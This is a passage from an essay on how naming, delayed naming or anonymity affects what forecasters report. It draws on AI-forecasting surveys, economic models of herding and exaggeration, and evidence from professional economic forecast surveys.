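| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
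| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk rating to medium? | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Will OpenAI raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to high? | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Will OpenAI raise its model autonomy rating to medium? | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Will OpenAI raise its persuasion rating to high? | Medium | 40% chance | No result, because OpenAI dropped the category |
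| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the three risk ratings that resolved, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The forecasters didn't demonstrate much knowledge of OpenAI's risk ratings, but three questions are far too few to conclude that they had none.

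The medians also hide some individual mistakes. Each of the seven problems in RE-Bench has an estimated maximum score, and the average of these maximums is 1.82. Epoch AI found that some people had forecast a score above 1.82, and judged from their rationales that they hadn't thought about the maximum. A leaderboard would penalise them, but readers would need to see each person's forecast and rationale to tell whether they had overlooked the maximum or deliberately forecast above it.

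The rationales also helped to check whether forecasters had understood the revenue question. The organisers had asked for annualised revenue, meaning the current rate multiplied up to a full year, but forecasters might have thought they meant the total for 2025. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecast, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the total. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify. Epoch AI's analyst tentatively concluded that most people had understood the question.

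OpenAI complicated the scoring by announcing its o3 model while the survey was open. The best score on FrontierMath went from 2% to 24%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. AI Digest took several weeks to update the reference figures in the survey. The project therefore ranks all forecasters together, and also ranks the 138 who answered before o3 separately from the 275 who answered after it.

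Among staff at the AI Futures Project who agreed to share their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen came 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st. Vollmer and Larsen answered after o3, and came 8th and 14th in that group. Kokotajlo answered before o3 and came 8th out of 138, which put him in the top 6% of people who had the same information, compared with just inside the top 10% overall.

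These ranks also indicate how much the announcement helped. If Larsen was 16th overall and 14th among those who answered after o3, then 14 of the top 16 forecasters (88%) had answered after o3, compared with 67% of the whole field. The late entrants may have been better forecasters for other reasons, but a single ranking would almost certainly have overstated their skill.

The project also reported where its staff did badly. Vollmer's worst question was SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo's was RE-Bench. All three had expected faster progress than occurred. This is more useful than the ranks for interpreting their next forecasts, because it suggests a direction in which they might err again. Epoch AI names two other forecasters who did well. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th.

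Optional naming has the same weakness here as on the Social Science Prediction Platform, but readers know why one well-known forecaster isn't named. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard because he was responsible for resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method. This removed the most obvious benefit he could have gained from deciding in his own favour, but he could still know his own forecasts and those of his colleagues when he made those decisions. A stricter scheme would have someone outside the organisation resolve the questions and would ask that person not to forecast.

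Some of the outcomes required decisions. The organisers resolved RE-Bench using a Gemini 3 Pro result on only five of the seven problems, and other models might have done better. The OSWorld outcome changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. A correction like that can change forecasters' ranks, so it makes sense to wait a little before publishing names alongside them.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. Entries closed on 25 January. Every question is optional, which makes taking part easier, but two forecasters near each other on the leaderboard may have answered different questions.

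### Usernames and anonymous questionnaires

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, scores people under usernames. Like the codes in the Philadelphia Fed's survey, a username links all of a person's forecasts, but the forecaster chooses it and can tell anyone whose it is. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard of one of the site's tournaments on 20 August 2026, with benshindel in second place and Hippopotamus_bartholomeus in third. Readers might guess who benshindel is but would struggle to identify Hippopotamus_bartholomeus.

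Bots took the other three places in the top five. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI agents held half of the top ten places. This matters for any project that plans to name forecasters later, because a good record under a code might belong to someone who forecasts unaided, someone who copies an AI system's answers, or someone who improves on them. A policymaker looking for an adviser would want to know which. The organiser could ask forecasters to declare what help they used, but could not easily check what they said.

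The research organisation RAND also uses usernames in its Forecasting Initiative. Participants give a probability and a rationale. RAND scores participants for accuracy and doesn't show their names or email addresses to each other. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, made a questionnaire about the future of AI that is anonymous by default. The AI Digest leaderboard and Metaculus let each forecaster decide whether and when to make their name public, rather than naming everyone at a set time.

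Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records, has published its members' individual timelines for AGI without their names. This shows more than a group median does, but people who know the members can probably guess who gave some of the timelines.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences and releases anonymised data. Outsiders can eventually score the respondents as a group, or compare different types of respondent, but can't find out how a particular researcher did. Murphy and colleagues note that later researchers went back to some of the people who had answered an early survey of this kind and matched their new answers to their old ones. Somebody must therefore have kept enough information to link the two sets of answers, and anonymity in the public data depends on whoever holds that information keeping it safe.

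The AI Impacts surveys also show why one person's single date for AGI might not mean much. The median date moved by 69 years when the surveyors asked about AI doing all "occupations" instead of all "tasks", according to a comment by the critic of LEAP's scenarios below *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. If an organiser published one of these dates under a researcher's name, readers could easily think the researcher was far more optimistic or pessimistic than they are.

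### Forecasters who grade themselves

Some people publish forecasts and check them later without an organiser. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checks how ten of their own predictions for the year stood on 13 August. The predictions cover five areas, including video, mathematics and playing games. For each area, the forecaster named one task they thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. They delegated much of the scoring to AI models.

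This format is clear, and the forecaster can't claim afterwards to have expected everything. But ten predictions are not many. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, independently of each other, would still see all five succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The criteria also leave room for judgement. One of the easier tasks was to play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, and people could reasonably disagree about how well ten-year-olds play.

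The AI 2027 forecasters graded their own scenario in February 2026, and several of them also entered the AI Digest survey. The survey is a better test of their skill because they answered the same questions as hundreds of other people, and the organisers ranked everyone with the same method. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the predictions were hard. A colleague of theirs resolved the survey questions, but he had to apply each decision to all entrants.

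### Forecasts from inside AI companies

Outsiders know very little about what employees of AI companies expect. In its first three surveys, LEAP had only 20 panellists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia combined. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of other experts, and these were rarely statistically significant. But the heads of the leading companies expect much faster progress than the median expert. Perhaps employees are more cautious than their bosses, or perhaps the employees who expect the fastest progress are too busy to answer surveys, but 20 people are too few to tell.

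One proposal is for AI companies to poll their own staff regularly and publish the results. A company could ask every researcher the same short-term questions, such as what time horizon METR will report in six months, and publish the distribution of answers and the response rate. Outsiders could then see whether the chief executive's public forecast was typical of the researchers' forecasts and, six months later, which was closer. Abaluck's proposal for regulating frontier AI also relies on insider forecasts.

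None of the projects described above is a poll of this kind. The AI Futures Project came closest when it reported how its own staff did in the AI Digest survey, but it is a forecasting organisation whose reputation benefits from good results, and it reported results only for the people who agreed. A company with products to sell would have more reason to publish a flattering poll and quietly drop an unflattering one. It could reduce this risk by committing to a publication date before asking the questions.

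The company would also be a poor choice to hold the names. An employee who thinks the next model will disappoint or be dangerous may not want to write this down where their employer can trace it to them. An outside organisation could run the poll instead, check that each respondent works at the company, and give the company only the anonymous results. It could ask employees at several companies the same questions on the same day, so that readers could compare the answers.

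## Why forecasters may report something other than what they believe

Employees of an AI laboratory may have reasons to misstate their beliefs even when managers can't trace their answers. Some may worry about looking foolish when their names are published, and others may want to top a leaderboard. Economists have modelled both motives, mostly for economic forecasters and stock analysts, and the two can push forecasts in opposite directions.

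### The honest forecast

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, begin with a forecaster who simply reports her best estimate. Everyone shares some public information, which points to a value m, the prior mean. The forecaster also has a private signal, which points to s. Each has a precision, meaning one divided by its variance: v for the public information and t for the signal. Her honest forecast is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

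honest forecast = (t·s + v·m) / (t + v)

Suppose public information suggests that the best AI system will score 50 on some benchmark at the end of the year, and a forecaster's own evidence points to 80. If the two are equally precise, she should report 65. Her evidence might just be her own interpretation of what everyone has read.

Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes do. They have half the variance when each forecaster's private information is as precise as the shared prior. If a benchmark score jumps to 80 after most people forecast about 65, they may all have been honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often mistakes this pattern for herding, which means moving a stated forecast away from what one believes and towards the consensus.

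### Shading a forecast to look well informed

Suppose the forecaster mainly wants readers to think that she has good information. Readers see her forecast and the outcome, and they know that better forecasters tend to get signals closer to the outcome. If they assume she is honest, they can infer from her forecast of 65 that her signal was 80. But she expects the outcome to be about 65, so she expects her signal to look about 15 points too high. She would look better informed if readers thought her signal had been 65. To make them think so, she has to report 57.5, which is what an honest forecaster with a signal of 65 would report.

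Readers who understand this will work back from 57.5 to 80 again, which gives her a reason to shade her forecast further. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this game reputational cheap talk, because the forecast affects her only through what readers infer from it. They prove that she can't credibly report her full signal once readers correctly anticipate what she will do.

She can still credibly report something coarser, such as whether her signal was above or below 50. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points around the public expectation, and her signal is as precise as the public information, readers who hear "above" should expect a score of about 61. That holds whether her signal was 52 or 80, so readers lose much of the information in it.

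Real readers probably aren't this sophisticated, so simple shading towards 50 can persist. It can also persist if the forecaster cares about accuracy as well as reputation. An organiser can help by committing in advance to judge forecasters only by the distance between forecast and outcome. In the model, the forecaster then does best to report 65. But the commitment binds only the organiser, and an employer who looks up a named forecast can still draw whatever conclusions it likes.

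The model also assumes that forecasters know no more about their own ability than readers do. Honest forecasts from people with better information are further from the consensus, so a forecaster who knows how good she is may want to exaggerate by moving her forecast further from the consensus than she believes is right. According to Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, the incentive to shade towards the consensus is stronger than the incentive to exaggerate when the outcome is very uncertain beforehand, and weaker when public information is already precise. This would suggest more shading on a question about AI in 2040 than on one about next month's benchmark scores.

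### Being wrong in company

Forecasters may also stay close to each other because being wrong harms their reputations less when others are wrong too. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who protect their reputations by copying other managers' investments and ignoring their own information. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides, *Reputational Herding* (2011), sum up the motive as "share the blame". A shared mistake does less harm in the model because smart managers see parts of the same truth and so tend to be wrong together, while the errors of less able managers are unrelated.

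A small example gives a sense of how strong this incentive can be. Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled. The skilled ones all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time, while the others might as well toss a coin. Two people answer a yes/no question, and readers assume that each gave their own view. Readers who know the outcome should then judge either forecaster as follows:

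| The forecaster was | Chance that the forecaster is skilled |
|---|---|
| Right, and so was the other | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, and so was the other | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

A forecaster looks better if the other forecaster agreed with her, whether she turns out to be right or wrong. Her reputation, which starts at 50%, barely falls if both are wrong but is ruined if only she is. Real experts' evidence overlaps less than in this example, so the gap between those two outcomes should be smaller in practice.

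Herding of this kind doesn't generally require skilled people's errors to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed this in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the paper by Scharfstein and Stein, who had thought the correlation was necessary. Suppose a "yes" starts out 55% likely, and each forecaster's evidence is independent and right 70% of the time. The first forecaster says yes. If the second forecaster's evidence points to no, it cancels out the first forecaster's evidence and returns her estimate to 55%, so she also says yes because she wants to be right. She would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so readers learn nothing from her answer.

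This second forecaster is being honest, because she does think yes is more likely, but the yes/no format hides her evidence. If she could state a probability, she would honestly answer 87% when her evidence agreed with the first forecaster's and 55% when it didn't. That is a good reason to ask forecasters for probabilities, and to collect them all before showing any to anyone.

Even if naming is delayed, forecasters may move their forecasts toward their colleagues', because readers will eventually learn who was wrong alone. A forecaster who expects her colleagues to be wrong in the same direction, as the Federal Reserve's policymakers all were on inflation for 2022, can expect to share the blame however long the delay.

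The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with high reputations herd less, because their standing protects them if things go badly. It also predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated. AI forecasters' information is probably highly correlated, because they read many of the same model announcements and benchmark results. Among them, a junior researcher would feel more pressure to herd than a famous one.

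### Exaggerating to win a contest

A leaderboard can have the opposite effect. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model, a very large number of people forecast at the same time, and those closest to the outcome share the prize. The forecaster with a signal of 80 is still most likely to be exactly right if she says 65. But her rivals also give some weight to the public information, so their forecasts cluster around 50, and the further the outcome is from 50, the fewer people will have forecast it correctly. She therefore gains by moving a little above 65, because her chance of being right hardly falls while the number of people she would share the prize with falls noticeably.

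If all her rivals were honest, she would do best to ignore the public information completely and report 80. But they have the same incentive, and once they spread out too, she gains less by moving away from 50. Nobody gains by changing their forecast when everyone puts this weight on their own signal:

C = (√(t² + 4vt) − t) / (2v)

With equal precisions, the weight is about 0.618, compared with 0.5 in the honest forecast. She therefore reports 50 + 0.618 × 30, or about 68.5.

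The distortion, here 3.5 points, is much larger when forecasters know less. If the private signal is only a tenth as precise as the public information, an honest forecaster gives it a weight of 0.09, while a forecaster in the contest gives it 0.27, three times as much. If forecasters have no private information, honest ones would all report 50, but in the contest their forecasts spread as widely as the outcome itself might vary. A wide range of forecasts on a competitive leaderboard is therefore not good evidence that forecasters know different things.

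### When a prize for the top score undoes a good scoring rule

Organisers who ask for probabilities usually score them with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. But this only guarantees honesty if forecasters care about the score itself, and many care more about beating other people. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who want both a good score and a better score than a rival. These forecasters typically do best by reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. They can then look overconfident even if their beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that events they consider 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

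Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely, and her only rival says 90%. If she says 80%, she beats him only when the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. If she says 95%, she beats him whenever it does happen, which raises her chance of winning to 80%, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825.

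In 2017, Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, ran a contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The prize can be status rather than money. Witkowski and colleagues note that the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% of forecasters "superforecaster" status. A delayed-naming scheme would create a similar prize if it released names with a ranked list. If it released the scores unranked, a journalist could quickly rank them.

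Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. They propose a lottery in which a better score improves a forecaster's chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half of their lead in Brier score. The forecaster who believes 80% has an expected 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Honesty is again her better choice, but the winner of a single question is close to random.

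With many questions, the organiser can run a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. But the proof that forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs holds only if learning one answer wouldn't change their beliefs about the others. It often would for questions about AI, because one strong new model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

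*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) describes an easier option for an organiser who can pay every forecaster. Each forecaster receives her own score minus the average of everyone else's. She can't change the other scores, so she still does best by reporting what she believes, and better forecasters earn more. This doesn't help when the reward is fame, because the organiser can't distribute fame so precisely.

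Someone who only wants the group's average may not mind some exaggeration. Suppose a large panel's signals average 80, and the outcome is 80. Honest forecasts would average 65 and contest forecasts 68.5, so the exaggerated average is closer. The honest average is too low because each forecaster gives half the weight to the same public information. But exaggeration misleads someone who wants to know what forecaster 17 actually believes.

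### What a delay might do to the penalty

None of these models includes a delay before naming. A simpler model, which is only an illustration, can show what a delay might do. Suppose the forecaster believes 65 and the consensus is 50. She chooses a forecast f to minimise

(f − 65)² + k(f − 50)²

where k measures how much she minds standing apart from the consensus, relative to how much she minds misreporting her belief. Her best choice is (65 + 50k) / (1 + k). With immediate naming and k = 0.5, she reports 60. If a delay cuts k to 0.1, she reports 63.6, and most of the distortion disappears.

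The values of k are invented, so 63.6 is not a prediction. The model assumes that the forecaster knows the consensus, that her penalty depends on her distance from it regardless of who turns out to be right, and that she gains nothing by standing out. It also assumes that naming forecasters later lowers k, but whether it does is the main thing an organiser would want to know.

Impatience alone wouldn't lower k much. If the forecaster discounts future embarrassment by 10% a year, a two-year delay cuts k from 0.5 to about 0.41, and she reports 60.6 instead of 60. For k to fall to 0.1, her situation would have to change during the delay. She might have a different manager by then, or people might have stopped caring about the question.

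The best reason to expect a large change is that readers may already know the outcome when they learn her name. If they penalise her for her squared distance from the outcome, she has no reason to report anything other than 65, because that is her best guess. Naming her before the question resolves loses this advantage.

Delaying the release of names would do little to encourage candour if a forecaster's colleagues can recognise her reasoning, her manager asks what she submitted, or she has already taken a public position. Marinovic and colleagues report that, according to industry experts, forecasters often seem to send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have prepared for public release. Changing the number takes effort, and they may worry that the survey's editor will notice the difference. A laboratory's chief executive who has told investors to expect rapid progress is unlikely to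 give a panel a more cautious forecast if their name will be attached to it in two years.

Lowering the penalty too far can also distort forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues combine the reputation and contest motives in one model and find that they cancel out only at one exact balance. With equal precisions and a signal of 80, a forecaster with no reputational concern reports 68.5. At the level of concern where the motives cancel out, she reports 65, which is what she believes. At twice that level she reports 61, and at four times that level she can no longer credibly convey her exact signal. If an organiser delays the names but keeps a prominent leaderboard, forecasters who used to be too cautious might become too bold.

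### What permanent anonymity takes away

Never releasing the names would remove the public penalty for making a forecast that differs from others' and the public prize for coming first, but it would also remove much of the reward for forecasting well. Marinovic and colleagues quote the economist Dean Croushore, who wrote about the Philadelphia Fed's survey in 1993. He thought its anonymity would make economists comfortable forecasting what they really believed, but noted that they couldn't claim credit for good forecasts or be held accountable for bad ones. He added that some economists thought this might make the forecasts less accurate.

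The quality of a forecaster's information depends partly on how hard she works. Suppose the consensus is 50, and she spends an evening on the question instead of a week, so her signal of 80 is only a quarter as precise as the public information. Her honest forecast is then 56. This is what she believes, but it is closer to the consensus than the 60 she would have reported under her own name after a week's work. Readers who saw only the 56 couldn't tell whether she was timid, lazy or honestly unsure.

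Cash prizes for accuracy, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, can replace some of the missing reward. But a few hundred dollars probably wouldn't persuade a senior researcher at an AI company to spend a week on a benchmark question. Public credit might, but delayed naming would make her wait two years for it.

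## Evidence on how forecasts change when names are attached

Nobody appears to have run the most useful experiment, which would tell forecasters at random that they will be named immediately, in two years, or never. Researchers have instead compared economic surveys that name their forecasters with surveys that don't, and have studied what happened when the Federal Reserve agreed to publish its meeting transcripts. The results conflict, partly because the people and their incentives differ as well as the naming rule.

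### Forecasters whose names appear in print

At the end of every year, *Business Week* asked economists to forecast the next year's growth, inflation and unemployment, and published their forecasts with their names. In *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters*, Lamont (2002) found that as these economists became older and more established, their forecasts moved further from the consensus and became less accurate. He concluded that concern for reputation explained this, since a newcomer has more to lose from an unusual forecast than someone with a secure position.

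Age could affect forecasts in other ways. A 60-year-old economist may rely on a model that worked in 1975, or may have stayed in the survey because he enjoys the attention. Everyone in the sample was named, so Lamont couldn't check whether the same people would have answered differently in private.

The spread of forecasts is also easy to overinterpret. Ottaviani and Sørensen plotted the *Business Week* growth forecasts for 1972 to 1993 and found that forecasters disagreed more in years when the consensus was further off, with the standard deviation of the forecasts rising by about 0.15 points for each extra percentage point of consensus error. Honest forecasters would produce this pattern too, because they have less public information to agree on in a year like 1974, just after the oil shock.

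Research on stock analysts provides better evidence that departing from the consensus can hurt a forecaster's career. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues cite research by Clement and Tse in which analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than their herding forecasts, the opposite of what Lamont found for economists.

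Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked for the opposite motive, a wish to stand out. They reasoned that employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that a correct forecast brings. Using 20 years of growth forecasts from the Blue Chip survey, which also prints forecasters' names, they found that the consensus was more accurate than almost every individual. Many forecasters still departed from it regularly, and the size of their departures depended on the kind of firm they worked for. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, departed furthest.

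Firms differ in more than how much they want publicity, which weakens this result. A one-person consultancy and a large manufacturer have different clients, models and reasons for forecasting. But the result still suggests a risk for AI panels, which might include both researchers at laboratories and people who make a living from newsletters about AI. If the organiser names them all, the researchers might become more cautious and the newsletter writers bolder.

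None of these studies includes forecasters who expected to remain unnamed. Stark (1997) repeated Lamont's test on the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey. His results contradicted Lamont's, and he suggested that anonymity might be the reason. If experience makes forecasters bolder only when their names are published, reputation is a better explanation than age. But the two surveys had different panels and questionnaires, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

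### Forecasters who exaggerate without their names

If naming pushes people towards the consensus, anonymous forecasts should be more spread out. Marinovic and colleagues found that they were when they compared the anonymous Philadelphia Fed survey with a named one, the Business Economic Outlook. They thought the anonymous forecasters might be exaggerating more, and didn't conclude that anonymity had made them more honest. They also thought the question needed more careful investigation. The wider spread could come from either honesty or exaggeration, since nobody knows how spread out honest forecasts would be.

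To get around this, they used a model to estimate how much weight forecasters of US output growth gave to their own information. An honest forecaster should have given it a weight of about 0.13, with the rest on public information. The forecasters gave it about 0.27. Suppose public information points to growth of 2% and a forecaster's own analysis points to 6%. An honest forecast would be about 2.5%, but the estimated weight produces a forecast of about 3.1%.

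In the same model, the estimated weight on reputation, as opposed to winning a contest, was 0.0047, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that competition mattered far more than fear of embarrassment. But the estimate depends on everyone starting with the same view of the economy, and Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that it would overstate exaggeration if people start with different views. Forecasters with too much faith in their own analysis would also produce the same estimate.

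*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) offers the most detailed evidence that anonymous forecasters exaggerate. Using the Philadelphia Fed's survey, it separates information that everyone has from information that only one forecaster has. A forecaster who wants to stand out would give too little weight to the shared information and too much to their own.

For shared information they used the previous quarter's consensus, which every forecaster can read before answering again. They then estimated this equation:

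outcome − forecast = α + β₁ × (forecast − own last forecast) + β₂ × (last consensus − own last forecast) + remaining error

If a forecaster uses all her information well, nothing she knew when she made the forecast should predict her error, so β₁ and β₂ should both be zero. A negative β₁ means forecasters overreact to their own information, and a positive β₂ means they give the old consensus too little weight.

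Gemmi and Valchev found a positive β₂ in three-quarter-ahead forecasts for all 15 economic series they tested. β₂ ranged from 0.44 for unemployment to 0.93 for state and local government spending. β₁ was significantly negative for 12 of the 15 series.

A forecaster might predict 2% real GDP growth when the consensus is 3%, then predict 2% again the next quarter. For real GDP, β₂ was 0.57, so growth should on average be about 0.57 points above her second forecast, leaving aside the constant α. She would have done better to move more than halfway to the earlier consensus.

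Gemmi and Valchev accept the industry experts' explanation that forecasters try to stand out even in an anonymous survey because they reuse numbers prepared for public release. They cite a questionnaire that the European Central Bank gave to its own anonymous panel. In 2008, more than 90% of respondents said they submitted their latest available forecast rather than preparing a new one, and in 2013 more than 80% did. They also note that the basic patterns are much the same in the Blue Chip survey, where names are public.

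This explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire covers European forecasters, and "latest available" could include an internal forecast that no client saw. If the explanation is right, a promise about names is more likely to affect answers to narrow questions. For example, a laboratory's chief executive has probably given a public date for AGI, but is unlikely to have published a forecast for the best score on some programming benchmark in December.

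### Strategy or overconfidence

People might ignore the consensus because they want to stand out, or because they overestimate their own analysis. The difference matters to an organiser because changing the naming rule would help only in the first case.

Gemmi and Valchev tried to tell them apart by running the same test on forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff. The staff prepare these forecasts for policymakers, and the Fed publishes them only after five years. If people were generally overconfident, the staff should be too. The table shows the estimates of β₂ for six of the series, with standard errors in brackets.

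| Series | Anonymous survey | Fed staff |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.18) |
| GDP price inflation | 0.81 (0.04) | 0.39 (0.37) |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.68 (0.08) | 1.11 (0.39) |
| Industrial production | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.01 (0.14) |
| Housing starts | 0.78 (0.05) | 0.01 (0.18) |
| Unemployment | 0.44 (0.11) | −0.10 (0.09) |

The staff look different on industrial production, housing and unemployment. Gemmi and Valchev call government spending the only exception to their finding of no bias, but their results also show a large and significant β₂ for consumer prices. For GDP price inflation, the staff estimate is too imprecise to rule out either zero or the survey's 0.81. There is only one staff forecast per quarter, compared with about 40 in the survey, so the test has much less power to detect a bias in the staff's forecasts.

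The staff's better results don't show that the five-year delay improves forecasts, because the staff also work as a team, have no clients to win and don't compete with each other in public. They might forecast the same way if the Fed published their numbers the next morning.

Gemmi and Valchev's other test is more persuasive. Forecasters also gave too little weight to newly published economic data, but they underweighted it less than the old consensus. A desire to be different explains this gap better than overconfidence, which gives forecasters no obvious reason to neglect other people's forecasts more than official statistics.

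They also estimated how strongly forecasters are motivated to differ from the average. In their model, a forecaster minimises her squared error minus λ times her squared distance from the average forecast, so she reports what she believes when λ = 0. Otherwise, the gap between her report and the average she expects is 1/(1 − λ) times the gap between her belief and that average. If λ is 0.5 and she believes 65 but expects an average of 60, she reports 70. The estimates of λ averaged roughly 0.7, which would more than triple the gap.

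If this is right, much of the disagreement in the survey doesn't reflect what forecasters believed. The model implies that the true dispersion of beliefs about real GDP was 44% of the reported dispersion. For government spending it was 2%, which would mean that forecasters who seemed to disagree widely agreed almost perfectly. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the model attributes some ordinary mistakes and sincere disagreements to strategy.

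Based on the model, exaggeration also seems to have made the consensus forecast more accurate. Its estimated mean squared error for real GDP would have been 47% higher if everyone had reported their true beliefs. *Biased surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2026), the journal version of the paper, still concludes that forecasters strategically stand out, and shows how researchers can correct for it.

Other economists attribute forecasters' biases to overconfidence, including Adam, Kuang and Xie in *Overconfidence in private information explains biases in professional forecasts* (2025). Broer and Kohlhas report in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that the patterns they found in professional forecasts also appear among people who don't call themselves professional forecasters. These people presumably have less public reputation to protect or promote, which counts against a purely strategic explanation.

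The main cause may be neither strategy nor overconfidence. *Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) showed that common tests can indicate herding, or its opposite, even when forecasters ignore one another. If each forecaster makes random mistakes, averaging the forecasts cancels most of the mistakes, so the consensus helps predict each individual's error. A test may then wrongly indicate that forecasters are deliberately positioning themselves around the consensus.

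Clements applied several tests to growth and inflation forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's survey between 1981 and 2013, and found little evidence of concerted behaviour in either direction. Gemmi and Valchev's results, from the same survey, held under stricter rules for removing outlying forecasts, which makes simple reporting errors a less likely explanation. But economists have decades of individual forecasts from this panel and still disagree about whether its members forecast strategically, so looking for similar patterns in two years of data from an AI panel won't settle the question.

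### Following the consensus without a public reputation to protect

A German survey shows forecasters' answers moving towards each other even though the organiser publishes only the consensus. In *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf (2009) studied 453 professionals who predicted, between December 1991 and October 2008, whether share prices would rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months.

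When the previous average forecast for US shares rose by two standard deviations, an individual became almost 14 percentage points more likely to forecast a rise, from a base of 39%. Younger forecasters followed the consensus more than older ones. Portfolio managers, whose pay depends on beating a benchmark, also followed it more.

Although young forecasters usually seem the most worried about their careers, Rangvid and colleagues rule out herding to protect reputations here, because outsiders can't see who made which forecast. They argue that the forecasters were thinking about other investors. If enough people expect shares to rise, they may buy them and push up the price, so it makes sense to take their views into account even if you think they are wrong.

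This explanation wouldn't apply to most questions about AI capabilities. If everyone on a panel expects a model to solve a difficult mathematics problem, the problem doesn't get easier. The explanation might apply to a question about the market value of an AI company.

Their case against reputation is also weaker than it looks. The German forecasters may have submitted views they had already given to colleagues or clients, as Gemmi and Valchev suspect the American ones did. They had also read much of the same news as the people whose average they seemed to follow, so their forecasts could have moved together without any copying.

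Researchers can deal with some of these problems by controlling what forecasters learn about each other, as in the Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts that Goldstein and Zilberfarb (2021) used in *Do forecasters really care about consensus?*. They found that respondents tended to move away from the consensus, but less so as inflation fell. Firms don't usually compete to sell inflation forecasts, so a wish to attract clients is a less obvious explanation here than in the American surveys.

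Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, designed an experiment with forecasters of German GDP. They told a randomly chosen group what share of forecasters had previously given a lower forecast than their own. Any later difference between this group and the rest should come from the information, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. An organiser could use the same design to test the effect of a promise about naming forecasters.

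Even a well-measured effect of naming forecasters may not hold for every question. *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises* (2021) reports that the biases in forecasts of economic data releases depend on how popular the indicator is. Journalists and investors follow a few AI benchmarks closely and ignore dozens of others, so forecasters may well respond differently to being named depending on the benchmark.

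### What policymakers did when they learned of a delayed release

The Federal Reserve provides the closest test of delayed exposure. Its staff taped policymakers' meetings on interest rates for use in writing the minutes. Most policymakers thought the staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Fed chair Alan Greenspan acknowledged that the staff had kept typed transcripts going back to 1976. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after a lag of about five years.

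Policymakers had always spoken in front of their colleagues, and they still did. But now the public would eventually read their remarks with names attached. If a five-year delay made policymakers feel as safe as permanent secrecy, their meetings should have stayed the same.

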